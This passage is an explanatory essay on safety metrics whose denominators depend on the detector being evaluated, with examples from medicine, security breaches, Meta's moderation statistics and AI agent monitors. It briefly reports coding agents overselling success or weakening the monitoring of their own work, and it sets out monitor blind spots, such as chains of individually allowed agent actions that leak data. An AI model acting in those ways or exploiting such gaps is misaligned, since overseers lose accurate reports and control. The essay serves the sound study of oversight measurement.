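# Safety metrics whose denominator is defined by the mechanism being evaluated

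## What a detection rate measures

A detection rate is the share of violations that a safety mechanism catches. Examples are the fraction of cancers that a screening test detects, the fraction of network intrusions that set off an alarm, and the fraction of harmful actions by an AI agent (a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) that a monitor flags. The numerator is the number of violations caught, which is usually easy to get because the mechanism records its catches. The denominator is the number of violations that took place, caught or not, and often nobody has counted them. If the denominator includes only the violations that the mechanism found, the rate is 100% no matter how many it missed.

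*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's dialogues against formal rules, for example on consent. In four case studies, each with 400 attack dialogues and 50 benign ones, no attack succeeded and no benign dialogue triggered a verdict. The paper explains this result by saying that the monitor detects every violation "by construction", so long as it extracts the relevant facts from a dialogue exactly. Complete detection is therefore a property of the design under that premise. Measuring how such a monitor performs on ordinary traffic still requires knowing the total number of violations, from a count that does not rely on the same premise.

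Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and reported three security incidents. In a 2026 follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

### The four possible outcomes

A *violation* is an event that breaks the stated rule, whether or not anyone notices it. A *detector* is the mechanism under evaluation, which flags suspected violations. It may be a classifier, monitor, scanner or inspection procedure. An *oracle* is a separate means of deciding whether a case really is a violation. A biopsy can serve as the oracle for a blood test, and a human reader for a content filter. An oracle can also be software. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 transcripts of AI coding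 sessions, used purpose-built judges to look for agents that oversold their success or weakened the monitoring of their own work.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), a paper on detecting camera tampering, applies the words "whether or not anyone notices it" strictly. A recording counts as positive if a tampering condition occurred at any moment in it, even if no alarm was raised, and as negative only if none occurred. The absence of an alarm or a reported incident is therefore not evidence that a recording is clean. The paper accepts only an exhaustive review of the recording or an authoritative record of how it was collected.

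Once the detector and the oracle have each given an answer, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | The case is a violation | The case is not a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector flags it** | Caught (true positive, TP) | False alarm (false positive, FP) |
| **The detector does not flag it** | Missed (false negative, FN) | Correctly passed (true negative, TN) |

The basic measures are ratios of these cells:

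$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP} \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{TP + FN}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of all violations that the detector flags, and it is what most people mean by a detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations. Specificity is the share of non-violations that the detector does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are violations, so it describes the traffic rather than the detector.

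Precision uses only the top row of the table, but recall uses the left-hand column, so it also needs a number from the bottom row, where the detector raised no alarm. *Detector Quality Metrics*, from the documentation of garak, a tool for testing language models, gives the same formulas for precision and recall. It requires the evaluation to run on a labelled dataset, in which the truth about each response is known, but in live use that truth is usually unknown.

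### One million sessions

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 1,000,000 sessions. A session counts as one violation if the agent broke the rule at any point in it. A monitor flags 500 sessions. Reviewers read all 500 and confirm 400 as violations; the other 100 are false alarms. Nobody reads the remaining 999,500. Assume that the reviewers are always right.

Precision is 400/500, or 80%. For recall, write *M* for the number of missed violations:

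$$\text{recall} = \frac{400}{400 + M}$$

The company does not know *M*. Its records give both cells in the top row of the table, but only the total for the bottom row, which is 999,500. They do not show how many of those sessions were missed violations and how many were correctly passed. Here are three splits that fit the records.

| Missed violations | All violations | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Prevalence |
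|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100% | 80% | 99.99% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 800 | 50% | 80% | 99.99% | 0.08% |
| 3,600 | 4,000 | 10% | 80% | 99.99% | 0.40% |

Every row agrees with everything the company has on file. Specificity hardly moves, because 100 false alarms are a tiny part of nearly a million innocent sessions however the rest divides. So the company could truthfully advertise 80% precision and 99.99% specificity for a monitor that catches one violation in ten. Overall accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor sorts correctly, is no better as a guide: it is 99.99% in the first row and still 99.63% in the last. (With 4,000 violations, a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.6%.)

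Scores that combine precision with recall have the same gap. garak ranks detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of the two, and sorts the scores into five tiers. With precision at 80%, the three rows give F1 scores of 0.89, 0.62 and 0.18, so the same set of records is compatible with grades of "Excellent", "Good" and "Critical", the lowest tier.

How wide can the range get? Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, worked this out for systems in which AI agents pick out items for a costly human assessor, who judges only what the agents have picked. Let *a* be the share of all cases that reach the assessor and *p* the share of those that the assessor confirms. The confirmed cases then make up a share *ap* of the total. The violations among the rest could be anything from none of them to all of them, that is, from 0 to 1 − *a*. Recall must therefore lie in the interval

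$$\left[\frac{ap}{ap + 1 - a},\; 1\right]$$

and without further assumptions nothing narrower is justified. In the example *a* is 0.0005 and *p* is 0.8, so recall lies somewhere between 0.04% and 100%. The bottom of that range is the case in which all 999,500 unread sessions are violations. Nobody would believe that, but the reason for disbelieving it has to come from outside the monitor's records. More traffic does not help either. Ten million sessions with the same proportions would give exactly the same interval, because the uncertainty does not come from a small sample. What does raise the floor is having people look at a larger share of the cases. Chang and Zhang's own illustration is a hypothetical conference at which AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and experts accept 120 of those, and there recall is at least 13%.

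Real monitoring is, if anything, less complete than in the example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what AI companies have disclosed about how they monitor the agents they use internally. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. After automated filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, whereas the imaginary company reads every flag. At OpenAI, by the report's estimate, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions were escalated for review. With so few flags read, even precision on the full set of flags has to be estimated.

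### Why misses are harder to see than false alarms

False alarms are easier to discover than missed violations. A reviewer who opens a flagged session can see that the flag was a mistake, and if the monitor also blocks actions, a user whose harmless command it stopped may well complain. A missed violation prompts no such review or complaint, and the session looks the same in the monitor's log as one in which nothing went wrong.

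This problem is an old one in medicine. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) as its typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has prostate cancer, only when his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on which men below the threshold have cancer. The PSA result determines who gets the biopsy that could show it to be wrong. Statisticians call the resulting distortion *verification bias*.

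*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, explains that leaving out people whose condition nobody verified overstates sensitivity (recall) and understates specificity. The bias is extreme in the example of the million sessions, where dropping the 999,500 unread sessions leaves only 500, all of them flagged. Recall becomes 400/400, and specificity becomes 0/100 because every innocent session left in the data is a false alarm. People rarely publish the specificity figure, though it comes from the same calculation.

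The lopsidedness shows up in the sample sizes of careful evaluations too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It let through 17% of the real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, but there were only 52 of these. That sample is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label the attempt.

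The classifier missed nine of the 52 dangerous actions (about 17%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. For the 40 false alarms in 10,000, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. A larger problem is that the 52 cases were identified because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also the hardest for a classifier to recognise, which seems plausible but can't be checked with these data, then 17% is too low as an estimate for all dangerous actions.

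Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in them. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions under the classifier. This result favours the classifier if the pipeline detects harm about equally well in both kinds of session, but it does not measure the rate of harm in sessions that the pipeline never flagged.

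An absence of flags can also mean that the detector was off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Counting flags on that traffic would have given zero, the same result as a working classifier would have given on 133 million harmless exchanges.

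### Why rare violations make it worse

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. Writing *r* for recall, *s* for specificity and *π* for prevalence,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + (1 - s)(1 - \pi)}$$

When *π* is small, the second term in the denominator, the false alarms, can be much larger than the first. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) gives an example from academic publishing, with 20,000 submissions and a detector that flags 80% of authors who broke the rule on declaring AI use and 1% of everyone else. If 1,000 authors broke the rule, the detector flags 800 of them and 190 innocent authors, so 81% of its flags are correct. If only 200 broke it, the detector flags 160 of them and 198 innocent authors, and only 45% of its flags are correct. The detector and its 80% recall are the same in both cases. A team that sees its precision fall this way may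 conclude that the detector has got worse, when violations have only become rarer. High precision doesn't show that recall is high, either.

Missed violations are hard to find because they are so rare among ordinary cases. If the monitor in the running example missed 400 violations, they make up 0.04% of the unflagged sessions, or about one in 2,500. An engineer who opened a few dozen unflagged sessions in the course of other work would almost certainly find nothing wrong and might take that as reassurance. If the monitor missed 3,600, the share is 0.36%, or one in 278, and a few dozen sessions would still most likely contain no violations. Yet recall is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second.

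## How the circular denominator arises

The company with a million sessions cannot compute recall, but it can compute something that looks like recall by counting the misses it happens to have heard about. Write *K* for the misses that somebody learned of without the detector's help, for example from a customer's complaint. With *TP* for the catches and *FN* for all the misses, as before,

$$\text{reported rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + K} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

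Known misses are a subset of all misses, so *K* cannot exceed *FN*. Because the two fractions have the same numerator, the reported rate is never below true recall, and the two are equal only when somebody has discovered every miss. When nobody has discovered any, *K* is zero and the reported rate is *TP*/*TP*, which is 100% for any detector that catches anything. The denominator is circular because its count of violations depends on what the detector under evaluation found.

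Suppose a company's monitor catches 400 violations and customers report another 20 that it missed. The reported catch rate is 400/420, or 95.2%, no matter how many other misses went unreported.

| Missed violations | Share of misses that customers reported | Reported rate | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 400 | 5% | 95.2% | 50% |
| 3,600 | 0.6% | 95.2% | 10% |

It helps to rewrite the formula with *r* for true recall and *k* for the share of misses that become known:

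$$\text{reported rate} = \frac{r}{r + k(1 - r)}$$

If only 1% of misses are discovered, a monitor with 10% recall will have a reported recall of 91.7%, and a monitor with 90% recall will have a reported recall of 99.9%. An 80-point difference in actual recall shrinks to about eight points in the reported figures.

The inequality depends on correct counts. If some of the customers' complaints are mistaken, *K* is too large and the reported rate could fall below recall. Using an estimate in place of *TP* can have the same effect. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta give an example with 100 removed posts, all rightly removed, and five known misses. If those five are the only misses, true recall is 100/105, or 95.2%. But if an audit sample happens to put precision at 95%, the formula gives 95/(95 + 5), or 95%.

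### Five routes to the same fault

The first and simplest way to create a circular denominator is to count only the detector's own catches. The company's annual report would then state that the monitor detected all 400 violations, with *K* equal to zero because nobody looked for misses. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) avoids this mistake. It describes a checker that looks for inconsistencies in HD maps, which are detailed digital road maps. In two case studies, the researchers had no complete list of the maps' errors, so they reported the number of violations the checker found, by map and by type, but no recall. They gave a detection rate only for a third study, in which they had inserted the defects themselves.

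The second route is to add the misses that outsiders happen to report to the mechanism's own catches. Software engineers have a standard metric that does this, *defect removal efficiency*, the percentage of defects that a team removes before release. Lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) include "defects not found" in the denominator, then approximate that term by defects found later. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, the software consultant Capers Jones (2011) gives a simple case in which developers found 90 defects and customers reported 10 in the 90 days after release, for an efficiency of 90%. He adds that an industry benchmarking group stops counting after 30 days and therefore gets higher figures. If only four of the ten complaints arrived in the first 30 days, the team would score 90/94, or 95.7%. Krishnan objects that the metric ignores how many customers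 use a product and how long it has been on the market; a product with no customers would score 100% because nobody would report a defect.

Replacing the customers' reports with an industry average does not fix the metric. Jones gives a US average of five defects per function point (a unit of software size), so an application of 1,000 function points should contain about 5,000 defects. But the average is based on defects that people found in more than 13,000 projects, so it also omits any kind of defect that usually goes unnoticed. On social media, the outside reports come from users. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) divides the content the company acted on before any user reported it by all the content it acted on.

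The third route is to check the truth only or mainly for flagged cases. This causes the verification bias in the PSA example, and checking a few unflagged cases too does not remove it. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) covers programs that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. If reviewers read the charts of every patient the program picked out but only a small, non-random group of the others, the reviewed charts may include too few of the cases the program missed.

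Suppose the company's reviewers read 2,500 unflagged sessions in addition to the 500 flagged ones, and the monitor missed 400 violations. The reviewers should expect to find about one of the missed violations. If an analyst pools all the reviewed sessions, the calculated recall is 400/401, or 99.8%, when the true recall is 50%. This happens even if the 2,500 are chosen at random, because the reviewers read every flagged session but only one in 400 of the others, and the calculation gives each session equal weight. Automated triage can make the imbalance worse. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), language models now remove some content from human review queues when the company is highly confident that it breaks no rule. That gives reviewers more time for likelier violations, but when a model is wrong, the reviewer who might have noticed never sees the post.

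The fourth route is to let the detector's output influence the labels, which can distort recall even when reviewers read every session. Suppose the monitor caught 400 violations and missed 3,600, and reviewers see its verdicts as they go through all million sessions. If they accept its "no alarm" verdict for nine out of ten of the missed violations, they record only 360 misses, and the reported recall is 400/760, or 53%, against a true 10%. Decisions made long before the evaluation can also influence the labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome from heart recordings, discusses data in which an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were observed, and cites work showing that unequal testing can bias the labels themselves. If a hospital's database lists every untested patient as healthy, and an algorithm helped decide who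 was tested, then a sick patient who went untested because the algorithm passed them is counted as a true negative (TN) instead of a false negative (FN).

The fifth route is to count only the traffic that the detector is connected to. In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of at least 145.5 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic for malicious activity, but an expired digital certificate meant that encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. The attackers used encrypted connections, ran about 9,000 database queries and went unnoticed for about 76 days. After an administrator renewed the certificate and inspection resumed, signs of an intrusion were recognisable. GAO dates the expiry to about ten months before the breach. The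 House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the lapse at 19 months, and adds that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

For all anyone knows, the device was excellent at recognising attacks in the traffic it did inspect. If *c* is the share of all violations that occur in traffic the detector receives, then

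$$\text{overall recall} = c \times \text{recall on connected traffic}$$

If 60% of all violations occur in the traffic a detector monitors, and it catches 95% of those, its overall recall is 57%. The 60% is *c*, which is a share of violations, not of traffic. A detector connected to 99% of a network can have a *c* close to zero if the intruders use the other 1%.

### How the figure rewards the wrong changes

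The company in the example can raise its reported rate without catching a single additional violation.

| What the company does | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400/420 | 95.2% |
| Makes complaints harder to file, so that 4 arrive instead of 20 | 400/404 | 99.0% |
| Narrows the rule to exclude a type of violation with 10 catches and 15 reported misses | 390/395 | 98.7% |
| Disconnects the monitor from a product with 50 catches and 15 reported misses, and stops counting that product | 350/355 | 98.6% |

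In the last row, the company catches 50 fewer violations than before, yet its score improves. Searching for misses lowers the score. If the company pays testers to review old sessions and they find another 100 misses, the rate falls to 400/520, or 77%. A manager whose bonus depends on this rate has a reason to cancel the testing, and a customer using it to compare two suppliers may well choose the one that searched less thoroughly.

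Nobody has to intend any of this. When the pandemic reduced Meta's capacity to review decisions, the company could not always offer users an appeal, though they could still register their disagreement. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that from early 2020 to early 2022 the company left those disagreements out of its count of appeals, since an appeal requires the opportunity for a review. That's a reasonable definition. It also meant that the number of appeals could fall because reviewers were unavailable, with no change in how many users thought Meta had made a mistake. (Appeals mostly reveal false alarms rather than misses, but the arithmetic is the same.)

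Agarwal and colleagues point out that such checks depend on settings the organisation being measured usually controls, including where the category's boundaries lie, how long to wait for reports and when to grant an appeal. They want someone outside the organisation to fix these settings in advance, and they argue that a drop in confirmed reports always needs an explanation and is never an improvement in itself. Their worst case is a platform that defines its accuracy as the share of its decisions that no complaint overturned. This figure is calculated from the complaint record, so the record cannot contradict it, and the platform can improve it by rejecting more complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but, as they read it, does not define the term, so it would allow this definition.

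The reported rate can also fall while the monitor works exactly as before. If a company narrows its rule and loses many catches but few known misses, *K* grows relative to *TP*, which lowers the rate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the number of catches next to any ratio, so that readers can spot a change of scope.

### A fall in the number of catches

Some organisations avoid rates and publish only how many violations they caught. This number has two unknowns in it:

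$$\text{catches} = \text{recall} \times \text{number of violations}$$

The monitor's log would show the same drop, from 400 catches one month to 200 the next, if the agents broke the rule half as often, if the monitor's recall halved, or if violations doubled while recall fell to a quarter of what it was.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation from online companies in the US, had to interpret a drop of this kind. The NZ Herald reported that the number of incidents fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024. NCMEC had expected some decline because it had asked companies to bundle related reports, but the 29.2 million figure was already adjusted to undo the bundling. Facebook accounted for the largest part of the fall. In December 2023 it had begun to introduce end-to-end encryption, which stops the company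 from reading users' messages, and NCMEC told a US Senate committee that encryption was the "likeliest factor". NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* also lists bundling and Meta's encryption among the factors that affected report volume. The explanation is persuasive, but it rests on the timing and on which platform changed, because the totals alone are equally consistent with a 19% fall in abuse.

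Meta's figures for early 2025 are easier to interpret because the company disclosed what it had changed. It took action on less content in a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of it before users did, partly because it had switched off some automated systems and required more confidence before removing a post. A bug caused the drop for organised hate on Facebook. Meta's separate estimates of how common violating content was stayed largely unchanged, apart from small rises on Facebook in bullying and in violent and graphic content, so fewer violations do not explain most of the fall in enforcement. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, doubts that even the separate estimates describe what is happening on the platforms, since the policy changes of January 2025 also affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. How reviewers label content can affect these estimates considerably.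 Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports an apparent rise in adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributes it to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work.

### Claims that are true by construction

Some claims of complete detection are correct. Suppose a rule forbids an AI agent to call the function that deletes files, and a program between the agent and its tools refuses every such call. A violation here is an attempted call to that function. Every attempt has to pass through the program, which checks the function's name against a list. *FN* is therefore necessarily zero, and the reported rate equals recall, at 100%. Sampling the actions that the program allowed would add no information, because none of them can be a call to the forbidden function. This is a stronger assurance than a statistical estimate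 could give, and for something like deleting a production database it may be what the operator needs.

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit enforces policies with deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. According to the project's README, as summarised in maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, the toolkit checks every tool call, resource access and message between agents before it goes ahead. The README reports a policy violation rate of 0.00% in red-team tests, compared with 26.67% for safety instructions in the agent's prompt. If the tests defined a violation as anything the toolkit's policy forbids, the 0.00% follows from the design, and the tests could only have revealed a programming error. The 26.67% would then be more informative, since it measures how often instructions alone failed.

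The defence holds only under certain conditions, which can be checked. Every action must go through the program, which was not the case at Equifax. The program must also work as written, and the definition of a violation must be the one in the code. If a company has promised its customers that agents will never disclose personal data without consent, but the program looks for strings of digits that resemble identity numbers, then the program is an ordinary detector for the promised rule. It can miss a home address, so its recall is again unknown. C-Trace, the dialogue monitor whose complete detection held only if it extracted the facts exactly, is an intermediate case, because its formal rule is exact but the extraction of facts from a conversation can fail. The company must also have stated its definition before counting violations, so it can't announce afterwards that whatever the program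 let through was never a violation.

When all the conditions hold, the 100% is correct, and the remaining question is whether the rule captures the harm. If 1,000 of an agent's attempted actions in a year would have been harmful, and the program stops the 700 that matched the rule, its recall is 100% against the rule but 70% against the harm. Nobody could calculate the second figure from the program's own records. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit does not connect a series of individually allowed actions that together form a malicious workflow, or notice when an agent passes invented content to a tool it may use. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email could leak the records without breaking a rule at any step, and the log would correctly show no violations. To learn how often such failures happen, somebody has to judge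 the outcomes of whole sessions by a standard other than the policy file.

### What the counts are good for

A circular figure is still useful if readers treat it as a description of the cases found. In the example, the company can use the 500 flags and 400 confirmed violations to estimate its reviewers' workload and decide how many reviewers it needs. Timestamps would show how quickly the monitor reacts. Confirmed cases also set a minimum for the total, so 400 catches and 20 confirmed complaints mean that at least 420 violations took place. Meta's scam figures for 2025 can be read in the same way. The company removed more than 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Mistaken removals aside, there were at least 159 million scam ads, but the figures don't show how many stayed up.

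The reported rate is useful as an upper limit, since recall cannot be higher than *TP*/(*TP* + *K*). A few known misses may therefore be enough to refute an ambitious claim, even if the people who complain are unrepresentative. Agarwal and colleagues note that selection makes the bound looser but cannot reverse it. In their example, a platform has removed a million posts and confirmed 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was right, recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, so the platform has fallen short of a 95% target.

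The count of catches must include violating posts that the platform removes by any method, or the limit will be too low, and *K* must be reduced to account for reports that the platform confirmed by mistake. If these counts are accurate, a 95% recall claim fails when known misses exceed about 5.3% of catches. The company in the example would need 22 confirmed complaints to contradict the claim, and it has 20. Its records would not contradict the claim even if true recall were 10%. Agarwal and colleagues would have the company report this result as "no contradiction detected" and treat the monitor's recall as unexamined.

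## Social media: the proactive rate and what can test it

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes a detection figure that works much like the reported rate in the previous section. Its *proactive rate* is the percentage of the content it acted on that it found and acted on before users reported it. Acting on content can mean removing a post, covering a photo with a warning or disabling an account. With *P* for the pieces that Meta dealt with first and *U* for those that users reported first,

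$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{P}{P + U}$$

A hateful post that no system detected and nobody reported is in neither *P* nor *U*. Meta acknowledges this where it defines the metric, and warns that the rate can change for reasons unrelated to its technology. If spammers share 10 million posts containing one malicious link, and Meta detects the link before any user complains, the rate rises during the attack and drops afterwards. The rate can also fall because users have become better at reporting.

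Meta's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% when the company first published it. In October 2021, Rosen, then the company's vice-president of integrity, put it at over 97% in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*.

If the detector under evaluation is Meta's own search for violations, then *U* counts the misses that users reported. The proactive rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of violations that Meta finds before users do, provided that the removals prompted by user reports were justified. The early figure was informative because it meant that Meta's search was finding at most about a quarter of the hate speech on Facebook. A limit of 97% is much less informative, because the true share could be almost anything.

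The proactive rate also goes up when Meta acts on fewer user reports, so the rise from 23.6% to 97% doesn't necessarily mean that detection improved. A Wall Street Journal article, which also ran as Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, describes internal documents about such a change. About two years earlier, Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the article, this inflated the technology's apparent success in the public statistics. Suppose a platform finds 3,000 hateful posts itself and removes another 1,000 after complaints, for a proactive rate of 75%. If it instead removes only 500 after complaints, the rate rises to 3,000/3,500, or 86%, and 500 more hateful posts stay up.

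### Why 97% and 3–5% could both be true

The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving the company in 2021. In a mid-2019 note quoted by Fox Business, a senior engineer estimated that posts taken down by the automated systems accounted for only 2% of the views of hate speech on Facebook. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the violence and incitement rules. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes another document, whose writer estimated that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of all the hate speech posted to it and called even this optimistic.

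Suppose users post 100,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 4,000 of them, 3,880 before anyone reports them and 120 afterwards. The proactive rate is 3,880/4,000, or 97%, and the share of hate speech removed is 4,000/100,000, or 4%. If users had never posted the other 96,000 messages, the proactive rate would still be 97%, but the share removed would be 100%.

Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies' policies, concluded that Facebook's public and internal statements were not technically contradictory, but saw them as part of a long-standing strategy to obscure information. Rosen denied that the company had misrepresented its progress, and he correctly described the rate as a share of the content removed. The rate is still easy to misread. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI now removed more than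 97% of content deemed hateful or dangerous. According to Jim Hamilton Blog's (2021) summary, the whistleblower complaint attributes to Facebook the claim that it proactively removes over 90% of "identified" hate speech, which readers will mistake for recall if they miss the word "identified".

Accounts of the leaked estimates use different units. The Journal describes shares of *views*. TheWrap's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Ex-Product Manager* quotes an internal document that gives 3–5% as the share of hate that Facebook acts on, with no mention of views. The two measures can differ greatly. If Facebook removes one hateful post after 10,000 people have seen it, and misses 99 others that ten people each saw, it has removed 1% of the posts, but the removed post accounts for 91% of the views. Conversely, a figure based on views leaves out any post that Facebook deletes before anyone sees it.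 If the 3–5% refers to views, the share of hateful posts that Facebook caught may therefore have been higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach 97%.

### Prevalence as the alternative

Rosen replied that critics were looking at the wrong number. He argued that removal is only one of the company's tools and must be used carefully, because mistaken removals can silence people who are describing or condemning hate speech. When the software suspects a violation but isn't confident enough to remove the post, the company can show it to fewer people. He therefore preferred *prevalence*, which Meta defines as the percentage of content views that showed violating content. A post that a million people see therefore counts a million times. For hate speech on Facebook, prevalence was about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half over the previous three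 quarters.

The argument has some force, because showing a hateful post to fewer people reduces harm, and a recall figure based on removals would not count that reduction. Prevalence also avoids the circular denominator, because Meta samples from all views, including views of posts that no system flagged and no user reported.

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* explains how Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that showed violations, from a sample of views. Meta draws the sample at random or by *stratified sampling*, in which it divides the views into groups and samples each group separately. At least two reviewers label each sampled item, and if they disagree, a third decides. For rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta publishes only an upper limit, for example "at most 0.05%". The samples cover the parts of the apps that account for more than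 90% of views, and multiple, but not all, languages. According to one of the leaked documents, Facebook had no classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, so much anti-Muslim content was never flagged. If a language has no classifier and is not sampled, hate speech in that language that nobody reports affects neither the proactive rate nor the prevalence estimate.

Prevalence does not give recall directly. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that recall is the number of violations a platform removes divided by the total number of violations, and that this total is the number of posts multiplied by the prevalence among posts. But Meta publishes prevalence among views. In the last quarter of 2021, it acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook and estimated prevalence at 0.02–0.03%. If, for illustration, there were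 a trillion views that quarter and 0.025% of them, or 250 million, showed hate speech, recall would depend on how many views the average missed post received.

| Average views per missed post | Missed posts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 million | 6.5% |
| 10 | 25 million | 41% |
| 100 | 2.5 million | 87% |

The calculation assumes that every action was justified and that all views of hateful content were of posts Meta missed. A platform that catches the posts with the largest audiences could have both low prevalence and low recall. Most users might be content with that, but it might not satisfy a person targeted by hundreds of posts that few people read.

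One of the two published metrics can worsen while the other improves. Between the figures that Rosen cited and the last quarter of 2021, the proactive rate for hate speech on Facebook fell from over 97% to 95.9%, while prevalence fell from about 0.05% to 0.02–0.03%. Judged by its proactive rate, Meta did slightly worse over this period, even though users' exposure to hate speech fell by about half.

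Prevalence is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Meta attributed the apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how it trains reviewers. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same main reason for increases in nudity and in violent and graphic content on both Facebook and Instagram, and in bullying on Facebook.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The company is also introducing more advanced AI to enforce its rules. If similar models do both jobs, a violation that the enforcement model misses could also be labelled harmless in the prevalence sample. The estimate would then depend partly on what the detector can find, which random sampling of views was supposed to prevent. Wei and colleagues argue for human labels because relying only on classifiers biases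 the estimate. How much this matters at Meta depends on how many of the AI's labels people check.

### What outside reviewers examined

Rosen also pointed to outside reviews of the metrics. In 2018 Facebook set up a Data Transparency Advisory Group of seven academics, led by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), the company paid the members a fixed fee in advance, so the payment could not depend on their conclusions. By the company's account, given in Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the group judged prevalence, the amount of content actioned and the proactive rate to be reasonable measures, and found Facebook's way of auditing its reviewers' accuracy well designed, "if executed as described". The members worked from confidential descriptions of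 how Facebook sampled, labelled and measured violations, so they could assess the design but did not vouch for how Facebook carried it out.

The group compared the metrics with crime statistics, where the police also want to know how many crimes never came to their attention. Davy adds in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the group called on Facebook to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics. Davy, a former data scientist in trust and safety, finds this unconvincing because the company already used these metrics internally.

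The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examined whether Meta had effective controls over how it prepared its figures, and whether it had calculated those for the last quarter of 2021 correctly. In May 2022 EY gave a favourable opinion on both. But it expressly gave no opinion on how Meta identified and labelled violating content, or on the appendix that describes how Meta samples views. For the 95.9% proactive rate, EY's opinion therefore means that Meta correctly divided one of its own counts by another. EY did not check whether the posts in those counts were hate speech, or look for hateful posts that Meta had missed.

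### Changes in counting, and recent figures

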